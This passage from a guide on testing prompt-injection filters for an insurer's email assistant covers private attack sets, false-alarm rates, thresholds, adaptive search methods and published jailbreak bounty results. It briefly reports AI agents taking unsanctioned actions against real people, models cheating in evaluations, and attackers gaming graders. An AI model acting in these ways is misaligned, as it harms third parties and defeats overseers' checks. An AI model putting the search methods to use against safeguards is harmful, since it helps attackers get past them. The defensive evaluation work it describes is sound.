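Public collections are a poor model for the private set. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) criticises many of them for drawing on hacking contests with narrow goals, such as making a model print a taunt. It argues that effective attacks on a real system are likely to be more specific to that system and harder to tell from its normal traffic. HiddenLayer sells this kind of testing, but the reasoning is sound. The insurer's writers therefore start from the two harms in the requirement, leaked personal data and unauthorised claim files. They list the people who normally write to the company, such as policyholders, garages and lawyers, and work out what an attacker could gain by posing as each one.

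The attacks should also look like the insurer's own mail, with its signatures, claim numbers and quoted replies, because the surrounding text can greatly affect whether a guardrail catches an attack. Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts in each benchmark. PIGuard then caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts, which did not contain the attacks Liu tested but had the same source and layout. A private set that copies the layout of a public benchmark can therefore be too easy even if every sentence in it is new.

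New wording alone seems to matter less. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in the product records of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52% of the records containing an attack from its training data and 56% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for the small difference to mean much, but PIGuard showed no visible advantage on the attacks it had been trained on.

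The writers group the attacks into 30 families of ten, because 300 versions of one idea would mostly test that idea 300 times. The insurer reports the detection rate for each family, since an overall rate can hide poor results in some of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on a set of new detection techniques, reports a perfect score on a benchmark that the researchers had built knowing what their detectors measured. When they tried 30 new attacks planted in business documents, the detectors caught every attack in three families, half of those in a fourth and a sixth of those in a fifth. A test with only the first three families would have produced another perfect score.

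Next, the insurer removes attacks that are nearly the same as public ones. A program can do the first pass by cutting each text into all its overlapping five-character pieces and comparing the two sets of pieces, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure, called Jaccard similarity, is the number of pieces the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. It is 1 for texts with the same pieces and 0 for texts with none in common. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) treat texts as near-duplicates at about 0.8 in *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own company's filter. They acknowledge that the method misses heavy paraphrases and translations. Someone who knows the public collections should therefore read the private set as well.

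Attacks newer than the filter's training data are the safest choice. The insurer asks the supplier when that data ends and looks for ideas in research and incident reports published later. The date of the underlying language model matters too. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that any modern base model was trained on well-known public sets, whether or not the filter's developer added them.

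Two people then label every text as malicious or harmless, independently and without seeing the filter's verdict. The insurer mixes in harmless emails so that the labellers have a real decision to make. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, used this method to check 200 supposedly harmless texts. The two labellers agreed on whether a text was harmless for 199 of them, but on whether it was about security for only about three quarters. A simple question gives more reliable labels. The insurer rewrites or drops any email on which its labellers disagree.

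Finally, the tester confirms that each attack arrives and works. Email software can strip or rearrange text, so an attack recorded as missed may never have reached the filter. Searching for the attack's exact words is unreliable. Liu found that AgentDojo changes the line breaks, so he ran each task with and without the attack and compared the resulting text. The insurer can do the same, then send each attack to a copy of the assistant with no filter. The insurer keeps the attacks that cause the harm at least once, and repeats this check if it changes the assistant's model.

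### Keeping the private set private

A filter that runs on the supplier's servers must receive an email to classify it. The supplier may then store the text, let its analysts read it or use it to train the next version. A supplier that routinely learns from customer traffic could do this without intending to cheat. Attacks sent from a test account are even easier to learn from, because when one account sends 300 in an afternoon, the supplier can infer that they are all attacks, including the ones the filter missed.

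The best protection is to run the filter on the insurer's own machines with no connection to the supplier. If the supplier doesn't offer that option, the contract should forbid it from training on the test emails, letting staff read them before the verdict, or keeping them afterwards. The insurer can also scatter the attacks among harmless emails over several days, so that nobody can identify them by their timing. If the supplier won't accept these terms, the insurer should treat all the attacks it has sent as disclosed and move them to the set of known attacks, where they can still be used to check updates.

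The insurer also writes a second set of 300 attacks from different families and keeps it offline, because a retest needs attacks that no version of the filter has received.

The attacks can leak in the same way through other services that receive them, such as a hosted language model that helps to write them or an outside testing firm, so the same terms should apply to those services. Within the company, only the few employees who need the attacks should have access to them.

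### Written, generated or bought

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People write the attacks | They know the business and can invent new ideas | Slow, and one writer's attacks tend to resemble each other |
| A language model generates them | Hundreds of variants in an hour | Variants may be too uniform, and a hosted model receives them |
| The buyer purchases a hidden set | Brings in outside ideas and saves time | Other customers may have the same set |

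Generated attacks can be too easy. Shire and Kim's main test included paraphrases written by a small language model. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.997 on those paraphrases and 0.983 on the rest of the material. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The gap is small, but nearly all the detector's errors were on texts from outside sources. But the attacks that a language model rewrote for Kramár and colleagues were much harder to detect than existing ones. The difficulty probably depends on whether the model changes an attack's approach or only its phrasing.

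The insurer combines the methods. A person writes the first attack in each family, a language model on the insurer's own machines drafts nine more, and the labellers throw out any that only swap a few words.

A purchased set can add families of attack that the insurer's writers would not have thought of. Before paying, the insurer should ask when the seller wrote the attacks, how many customers have them and whether any of those customers sell filters. A set sold as hidden has no advantage over a public one if the filter's supplier has already bought it. The insurer should also label a sample itself.

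### Ordinary traffic

The insurer takes every email from two working days several weeks apart, about 400,000 in all, and keeps repeats so that the proportions stay natural. Researchers usually remove duplicates. In the public datasets Fomin checked, 10.5% of the texts had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were harmless. A buyer needs the repeats to measure how many emails the filter would wrongly block each day. For example, an automatic delivery notice that arrives 5,000 times a day would add 5,000 blocked emails a day if the filter flagged it.

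Other people's text is a poor substitute for the insurer's own, because false-alarm rates vary widely with the type of text. ProtectAI's second detector flagged only 1.2% of the business emails in Liu's study, but 30% of the harmless results that AgentDojo's tools returned and 67% of those from τ-bench, another set of simulated tasks. None of these results contained instructions. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. An agent usually needs several tool results to finish a task, so false alarms accumulate, and ProtectAI's detector would have interrupted 69% of AgentDojo's tasks. If the insurer later uses its filter to scan results from the claims database, it will need a separate sample of those.

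The subject of a text can also affect how often it is wrongly flagged. Shire and Kim trained a simple word-based classifier that wrongly flagged none of their medical texts but 25% of their legal ones, which came from European human rights cases. This difference is relevant to an insurer because it gets a lot of letters from lawyers.

Ordinary traffic also contains a few real attacks. If the filter catches 18 in a day and the tester counts them as false alarms, they use up 18 of the 200 that the requirement allows. The checking team therefore has to read every flagged email before the tester counts it as a false alarm.

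Using real emails raises a privacy problem, since many contain medical details and the test may send them to a new supplier. One option is to run the filter on live traffic in log-only mode, where it scores every email but blocks none. AI in Testing Daily recommends that every team do this before switching on blocking. Log-only mode avoids creating a second archive of customers' emails, but it still requires a data agreement. The assistant has no protection during this period, so employees must approve everything it does.

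### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some harmless emails are much more likely than others to set off a filter. At the insurer, these include security newsletters, warnings from banks, instructions from its own IT department and messages from customers who ask it to ignore their last email. A customer may also forward a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine. The insurer collects a few hundred of these emails and reports their false alarm rate separately, because mixing them into a normal day's traffic would distort the overall rate.

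Researchers call the tendency to block such text over-defence. An early test for it is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). Li and Liu compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find words typical of attacks, and had a language model and three people with security expertise narrow down the list. A language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results. The table shows how five filters did on NotInject and on separate attack sets.

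| Filter | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 99% | 97% |
| ProtectAI's second detector | 43% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28% |
| InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own filter | 13% | 77% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless sentence. Llama Guard raised almost no false alarms, but it looks for harmful content in general and missed most of the injections. These are old versions, and Meta has since improved Prompt Guard a great deal. In Liu's study, the two current Prompt Guard models flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless tool results.

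Li and Liu reduced over-defence by adding to InjecGuard's training data generated sentences that were harmless but contained suspicious words. The improvement did not carry over to every kind of text. PIGuard, which gave Liu the same scores as InjecGuard on every input, still flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless results.

Shire and Kim found a similar limit. Their best detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in their main test, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar subjects. They had taken these 872 prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions. When they added harmless look-alikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on look-alikes they had written themselves but remained common on the public prompts. A supplier's good result on NotInject is therefore weak evidence of how its guardrail will treat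 the insurer's newsletters.

Raising the threshold may not help either. In one run of the same detector, about a third of the harmless look-alikes got an attack score of 0.9 or higher, with few scores in the middle. A threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many attacks. The 31% rate comes from a deliberately difficult set and doesn't predict the rate in a normal inbox, but it suggests which emails the checking team will see most often.

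Adding detectors can make over-defence worse. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, extra detectors for planted instructions raised the number of flagged NotInject sentences from 3 (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%). The insurer should therefore include its look-alikes in the retest after every repair.

### How rare attacks affect the numbers

Suppose 1 email in 10,000 is malicious. Of the insurer's 200,000 emails a day, 20 are attacks and 199,980 are harmless. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate blocks 18 of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless emails. Only about 1.8% of the blocked emails are malicious.

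The share of blocks that are right is called precision. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of emails that are malicious, then:

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is tiny, f has to be tiny too, or false alarms will far outnumber the attacks. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90% and only the false positive rate changes.

| False positive rate | Harmless emails blocked per day | Attacks caught per day | Precision |
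|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 18 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 18 | 47% |

To wrongly block no more than 200 emails a day, the insurer needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Goehausen and Sousa, like many researchers, use 1% as their limit. At that rate, the insurer would have 2,000 false alarms a day, ten times as many as it can handle. If checking an email takes a minute, that would mean 33 hours of work a day instead of a little over three.

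Even at 0.1%, eleven out of twelve blocked emails are harmless. That can be acceptable, because the team only has to release them. But people who release almost every email may stop reading them first, so the insurer could add a few known attacks to the queue to check that the team still catches them.

In practice, the detection rate falls below 90% when the threshold rises. Fomin's probe caught 60% of planted instructions at a false positive rate of 3%, but only about 20% when Fomin raised the threshold to lower the false positive rate to 0.4%. The insurer's limit is a quarter of that 0.4%.

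### Fixing the threshold once

The insurer sets the threshold before it runs any private attacks. It puts the first day's 200,000 emails through the filter, removes any real attacks from the results and sorts the rest by score. A threshold just below the 200th-highest score would flag 200 harmless emails. Because some days will be worse, the insurer picks a threshold that flags only 150. It then tests that threshold on the second day's emails. If the filter wrongly blocks more than 200, the insurer has to raise the threshold and check it on a third day, because it has used the second day for tuning.

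This second check matters because a threshold always looks good on the emails used to set it. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless texts used to test the detector, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors and that a company would have to set its threshold in advance.

From then on, the threshold stays the same for known attacks, private attacks, look-alikes and the adaptive test. Incoming emails aren't labelled with the benchmark they resemble, so the working system has to use one threshold for all of them. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset gives the filter an advantage in testing that it won't have in use. The best thresholds for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

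Goehausen and Sousa's results show how much this help can raise a filter's scores. With one threshold for all 16 of their datasets, their filter's F1 score was 80% on BIPIA and 75% on a role-playing benchmark. When they chose a separate threshold for each dataset to match a competitor's false positive rate, the same filter scored 92% and 84%. Their headline results use the single threshold, and they acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same texts used for scoring slightly overstates performance.

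They also object to the false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2% advertised for Lakera Guard, a competing product. They say the figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with the filter tuned for each customer. A buyer who does not get the same tuning can't expect the same rate. Tuning is still legitimate, and the insurer should welcome it if the supplier tunes the filter on the first day's emails and then leaves the setting unchanged.

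A detection rate applies only to the texts it was measured on, even when the false positive rate is stated. Meta reported that its first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. *PromptShield* (2025) found that the same model caught 12.8% of attacks in other data at the same false positive rate.

Other settings need to be held constant along with the threshold. The wording of a language-model judge's instructions has a similar effect. Fomin gave one judge four different sets of instructions, and its detection rate for planted instructions ranged from 11% to 93%. The set that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one benchmark. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's study, accepts a label for a text's source. Changing the label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false positive rate on τ-bench from 86% to 4%. The insurer records all such settings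 with the version number and uses the same ones in production.

A new version of the filter needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that worked best in validation ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean something quite different after an update. If the supplier retrains the filter, the insurer resets the threshold on ordinary traffic before sending any attacks.

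## Running an adaptive test

An adaptive test has no fixed list of attacks, so the tester can't know how long it will take. It starts with a goal, such as making the insurer's assistant send an invented customer's bank details to an outside address. It ends when an attack achieves the goal or the budget runs out. The filter's threshold and other settings stay as the insurer set them throughout the test.

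### The search loop

Whether a person or a program does the work, most adaptive attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Send them to the target and score how close each one came to the goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the search so that the next candidates build on them.

Scoring needs the most care. If the tester records only success or failure, forty failed attempts all look the same, and the tester has to guess what to try next. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, then gave the rating and the target's response to the model writing the attacks. With an email assistant, the tester can score an attempt by whether it got past the filter, made the assistant attempt a tool call, or caused the harm.

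A program may also raise its score without getting closer to the goal. One attacking model the team trained earned high scores by exploiting a quirk of language models, so those scores were useless for judging the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Four ways to search

Gradient methods use the target's internal calculations to work out which small changes to a text would bring it closer to the goal. The tester needs a copy of the target's learned weights and a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues report that the best-known version makes 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens. They consider these methods unreliable for text and generally recommend the alternatives.

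However, a skilled attacker using a gradient method can expose a weakness that an easier test misses. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked a jailbreak detector that reads the protected model's activations. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, even against an attack modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar's first variants did not beat it consistently either. After they redesigned the attack's objective, it succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in the strongest setting. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a test adaptive even if the attack was weak.

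Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector. Their best attack on it, with full access to its workings, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They designed both the detector and the attack, so an outside team might find a stronger attack.

Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself, rewarding it for attempts that score well. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five tries for each attack goal, using an attacking model without safety training. Few buyers have such a model or the staff to train it.

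Model-guided search shows the attacking model earlier attempts and their scores, without retraining it. The version that beat most of the 12 defences wrote eight candidates per round. It kept good attempts of different lengths and styles so the search would not settle on one idea too early. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 of their 800 queries, and results varied widely between runs. Several fresh starts will probably find more attacks than one very long run.

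Some of the software for this kind of search is free. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers that developers normally use to improve a program's prompts and used them to make a model's answers more dangerous. Another model scored the danger from 0 to 1. In at most four optimisation steps, the most effective optimiser raised the average score from 0.09 to 0.79 for a small Qwen model and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study tested models without a separate filter, and the optimisers rewrote the operator's own instructions, which an outsider sending an email can't change. An insurer could use the same tools, but it would have to make them rewrite the email instead.

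In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes using universal jailbreaks from "intensive automated red-teaming" to improve its filters for GPT-5.6. Neither source gives a cost per successful attack, and the price of a serious automated test remains poorly documented.

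Human testers need only the access a real attacker would have. They can use what they know about the business, change tactics completely after a failure, and notice openings that nobody thought to score. They are also expensive, and their performance varies widely, as it did in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Skill needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
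| Gradient | Full internals | Very many queries and heavy computation | Machine-learning research | Fluent, plausible text, and everything if the objective is badly chosen |
| Reinforcement learning | Responses and a detailed score | Many tries, plus training | Machine-learning engineering | Real attacks, when a quirk in the scoring pays better |
| Model-guided search | Responses; filter scores help | Tens to hundreds of queries per goal | Software engineering and careful scoring | Ideas outside its current line of attack |
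| Human testers | Responses | Wages or prizes | Security experience and knowledge of the business | Small variations that take hundreds of tries |

For most buyers, it makes sense to combine a model-guided search that covers every goal with human testers who concentrate on the difficult ones. A gradient test is worth adding when attackers can download the filter, because they can then run one too.

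### Feedback, knowledge and a safe copy

The insurer's contract already states what the attacker can see. If the practice account with the supplier shows a score, the automated search can use that score. Attacks sent through that account count as disclosed, so they can't serve later as private attacks.

Giving testers more feedback than a real attacker would get can be worthwhile because it saves expensive hours. A tester who can read the filter's log learns in one attempt what an outsider might need twenty to work out. But if that tester succeeds, others can object that they had too much help. The insurer can avoid this objection by withholding the logs from testers during the counted test. If no attack succeeds, it can run a further session in which testers can read the logs, and report that result separately.

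Testers should know which defence they face, because the contract assumes that the attacker does. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system. If testers have to guess the product's name, the insurer pays for that time and learns nothing from it.

The testers work on a copy of the production system that contains only invented customers. Each has unique details, such as a bank account number that appears nowhere else, so software can search every outgoing message for leaks. The copy's outgoing mail goes to a folder instead of the internet, and its claim files cannot trigger payments.

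These barriers also confine the automated attacker, which is an AI system instructed to cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The insurer's attacking program should be able to connect only to the test copy, the supplier's practice account and the model that writes the attacks.

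The copy must otherwise run the same code as production, including the code that acts on the filter's result. During Anthropic's first large test of its filter, one report seemed to show a complete bypass. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced it to a programming error in the surrounding system, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had correctly flagged the answer.

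### When to stop

For a single goal, the tester stops after a confirmed success or when the budget is used up. The insurer should write down the budget before testing starts. Otherwise a manager can end the test early, before any attack has succeeded, or a tester can carry on for months until one succeeds.

Automated attempts and hours of human work need separate limits, since a program can make a thousand attempts overnight and a person may spend a morning preparing one. The automated limit should be high enough for the search to improve on its early attempts. With GPT-5 Mini as the protected model, the median successful search by Nasr and colleagues took 45 to 82 queries, depending on which of the four guardrails was in place. These medians exclude goals the search never achieved, so they understate the effort needed to attack a resistant system.

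AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable. It is suitable for measuring a detection rate on a private attack set. It is less suitable for an adaptive search, because results look stable after fifty failed attempts in a row even though the fifty-first could succeed.

### Beating an undefended copy first

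The testers may achieve nothing because the system is strong or because they are unskilled. To find out which, the insurer first has them attack a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. If they can't get this unprotected copy to misbehave, they aren't qualified to certify the protected assistant.

The same exercise shows which goals are useful for testing the filter. In one challenge in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the share of submissions that beat GPT-5 rounded to 0.0% both with and without Protect AI's detector.

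Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar when they ran a sample of the prompts from their first test against several set-ups. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% against the ordinary model, and 0.5% with filters on both prompts and answers. The filters made a large difference, but more than four fifths of the prompts failed even against the model with no safety training, probably because testers had changed the questions so much in trying to disguise them.

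The comparison works only if the same testers put about the same effort into attacking both copies. In the contest, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9% of the time without Prompt Guard and 24% with it. This is probably because different people tried the two versions, or because people had learned from one before trying the other, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

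A very robust model can make good testers look incompetent. For example, a quarter of the searches against GPT-5 Mini failed even with no defence in place. If the insurer's testers fail on the unfiltered copy, the insurer can swap in an older model and let them try again. If they beat that one easily, they are competent, and much of the system's resistance comes from the newer model.

### Checking that a bypass still does harm

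An attacker needs useful answers, and disguising a request to get it past the filter makes the answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this drop by applying two evasion techniques to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly when they asked normally, 49% with one technique and 32% with the other. Either technique would make the model much less reliable for an attacker who wants technical help, but the drop varied so much that the researchers expected attackers to find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

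The insurer's harms are easier to check than the quality of scientific advice, because a tester only has to establish whether the invented account number left the system. For each apparent success, the tester resets the copy, resends the final email by the normal route and checks the log for the harm. If the email causes the harm only sometimes, the goal still counts as achieved, because one occurrence is enough under the contract.

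If a language model grades the attacks, someone has to check its grading. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, for example with very long answers that scored well but would be of little use to a criminal. Automated attackers can also exploit weaknesses in a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

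### Anthropic's tests of its own filter

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of people's attempts to beat successive versions of a filter. The filter, called Constitutional Classifiers, screens for requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates the filter's training examples from a set of written rules, the "constitution".

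For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

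However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much gives a filter a large advantage in a security test, but no company could sell it. The researchers then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so their results and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

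In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, over about 3,700 hours, to get Anthropic's system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's announcement. The system held for five days, and the company would have reported a clean result if it had stopped then. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

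Participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation the company could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the filter. Both choices helped the attackers. But an attacker with a serious purpose could spend much longer than a week.

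Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems, including the older pair of filters and the combined filter from the first section. They counted a find as "high-risk" when a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk finds | Queries by testers | Finds per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
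|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version did best: no tester found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Its cost of 3.5 is relative to the older filters, not to the model they protect. It also refused less ordinary traffic than the older pair, so its strength did not come from blocking more.

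These counts are small. If the older pair and the production version were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 15% of the time. Combining the three newer systems gives 8 finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Both calculations assume that all queries were equally good, but they were not. Between rounds, the researchers changed the prizes, replaced four of the eight questions and protected different models.

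On this record, adaptive testing separated the older design from the newer ones but did not settle the order among the newer ones. Testers also showed that they could exploit filters that judged prompts and answers separately. That finding led directly to the combined design, a change the developers could not have identified from a static test's percentage.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme is therefore not a substitute for hiring a few highly skilled testers.

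### How long experts need

If skilled attackers eventually beat every system, a pass-or-fail test will record every system as broken, so it is more useful to measure how long the attackers take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. For two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The expert used a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to invent a new attack for the second.

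The same system can also be strong in one area and weak in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Developers had put their effort into biological misuse. An insurer can infer very little about how well a filter handles forged claims from its excellent record against weapons questions.

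More recently, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, that OpenAI addressed the ones it knew about, and that AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

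All these figures are for experts jailbreaking whole systems. Beginners would take longer. Nobody has published comparable times for planted instructions in business email, but automated searches needed fairly few queries against commercial filters, which suggests that the times could be shorter.

### The insurer's first round

The insurer's contract allows for 60 goals, up to 500 emails per goal, and two testers for ten working days, or about 160 hours. The system fails if even one goal is achieved, so the insurer can discover a failure without using all of this. It begins with 30 goals, 100 automated attempts per goal and 40 expert hours. Half the goals involve leaked data and half involve unauthorised claim files, and together they use every route by which text reaches the assistant.

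Before the counted test, the automated search attempts all 30 goals on the unfiltered copy. The insurer has decided in advance that the search and the testers together must achieve at least 20 of them on that copy. If they don't, the insurer repeats the check with an older model before deciding whether it needs better testers. Goals that nobody achieves without the filter stay in the whole-system test, because the requirement covers them, but the insurer doesn't credit the filter with stopping them.

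The search then makes up to 3,000 attempts on the full system. The testers divide their time like this:

| Task | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Check the copy, the goals and the software that detects success | 4 |
| Attack the unfiltered copy | 6 |
| Attack the full system | 20 |
| Improve the automated search's near misses | 6 |
| Confirm successes and write them up | 4 |

The testers work most of their 20 hours before seeing what the search has found, so that they don't just follow its ideas. Splitting the 20 hours evenly would leave 40 minutes per goal, too little to develop anything new. It makes more sense to look for one approach that works against several goals and then adapt it.

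Expert time accounts for most of the cost. Suppose an automated attempt costs 10 cents in model fees and an expert costs $150 an hour. Then 6,000 attempts, including those on the unfiltered copy, cost at most $600, while 40 hours of expert time cost $6,000. The insurer could double the automated attempts for at most another $600, but the evidence that searches level off suggests using the extra attempts to start new searches rather than extend old ones.

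If the testers confirm even one success, the fallback in the requirement applies. The insurer still finishes the round, because the supplier will repair the filter better with ten examples than with one. If nothing gets through, the insurer uses the remaining 120 hours to test the other 30 goals and send up to 400 more emails for each of the first 30. A clean first round isn't enough for the filter to pass, because Anthropic's testers made one high-risk find in 1,736 hours against its production filter, and at that rate testers would nearly always find nothing in 40 hours.

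### A test for a tenth of the budget

A small firm might have 300 automated attempts and four hours of an expert's time. Spending 100 attempts on each of three goals is better than spending ten on each of 30, because most ten-attempt searches would end before they produced anything useful. The firm should pick the harms that would damage it most and that an outsider could most easily profit from.

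The tester spends one of the four hours on the unfiltered copy, two on the full system, and the last confirming results. If the firm has no security specialist, it can hire one for half a day and have its own staff prepare the copy beforehand, since setting up dummy accounts takes more patience than expertise. The firm should try obvious attacks first, because the weaker system in AISI's comparison lasted ten minutes against a known method, and four hours is plenty of time to find that kind of weakness.

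Four hours of testing without a successful attack, on the other hand, is little evidence that the filter would stop a determined attacker. The firm can ask the supplier for the full report of a larger adaptive test on the same version. Several customers of one supplier could also pay jointly for a proper test of the filter, although each would still have to check its own assistant. If the firm can't afford a larger test, it can limit the harm a successful attack could do by letting the assistant draft emails but not send them.

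## Reading the results: zero failures, repeated attempts and the decision

An adaptive test can end without a single successful attack even when the true attack success rate is above zero. How far above zero it could be depends on the number of trials. Suppose every trial has the same probability p of success and no trial affects another. The probability that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

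(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but the smallest tests this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A tester therefore needs 59 trials without a failure to support a claim of "under 5%" and 299 to support "under 1%". The insurer's 60 attack goals would give a limit of 4.9% if the testers achieved none of them. To reach 1% at the first round's pace, the insurer would have to pay for about 400 expert hours.

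If one attack succeeds, the tester needs 93 trials instead of 59 to support "under 5%". The tester can't leave that success out even if the supplier has since fixed the problem, because the repaired filter is a different product and its count of trials starts again at zero.

### Why ten variants are not ten trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but variants of one attack usually aren't. If a filter detects the idea behind ten variants, it will probably stop them all; otherwise, it may miss them all.

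A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If N attacks come in families of m, they are worth about as much as this number of independent attacks:

effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a family, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different families) to 1 (identical). The insurer's private set has 300 attacks in families of ten. If the filter stopped all of them, the upper limit would be 1.0% for ρ = 0, 5.3% for ρ = 0.5 and 9.5% for ρ = 1.

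Nobody can estimate ρ from a clean run, because every outcome is the same. The safe choice is to assume the worst case and count each family as one trial, which gives the insurer 30 trials instead of 300. Attacks should be assigned to families before the test, because a tester could otherwise split one idea into three families afterwards to make the sample look bigger.

### Attacks unlike the ones in the sample

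The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attacks the tester wants to know about. If a filter blocks 50 prompts drawn at random from a public collection, the 5.8% bound applies to the rest of that collection but not to next year's attacks, because nobody can draw a random sample of those.

Tests of Anthropic's models show how large the difference can be. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, makes Shade, an automated attacker that plants instructions in material an agent reads. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two versions of Shade in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Both versions made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts and the newer one in 91%.

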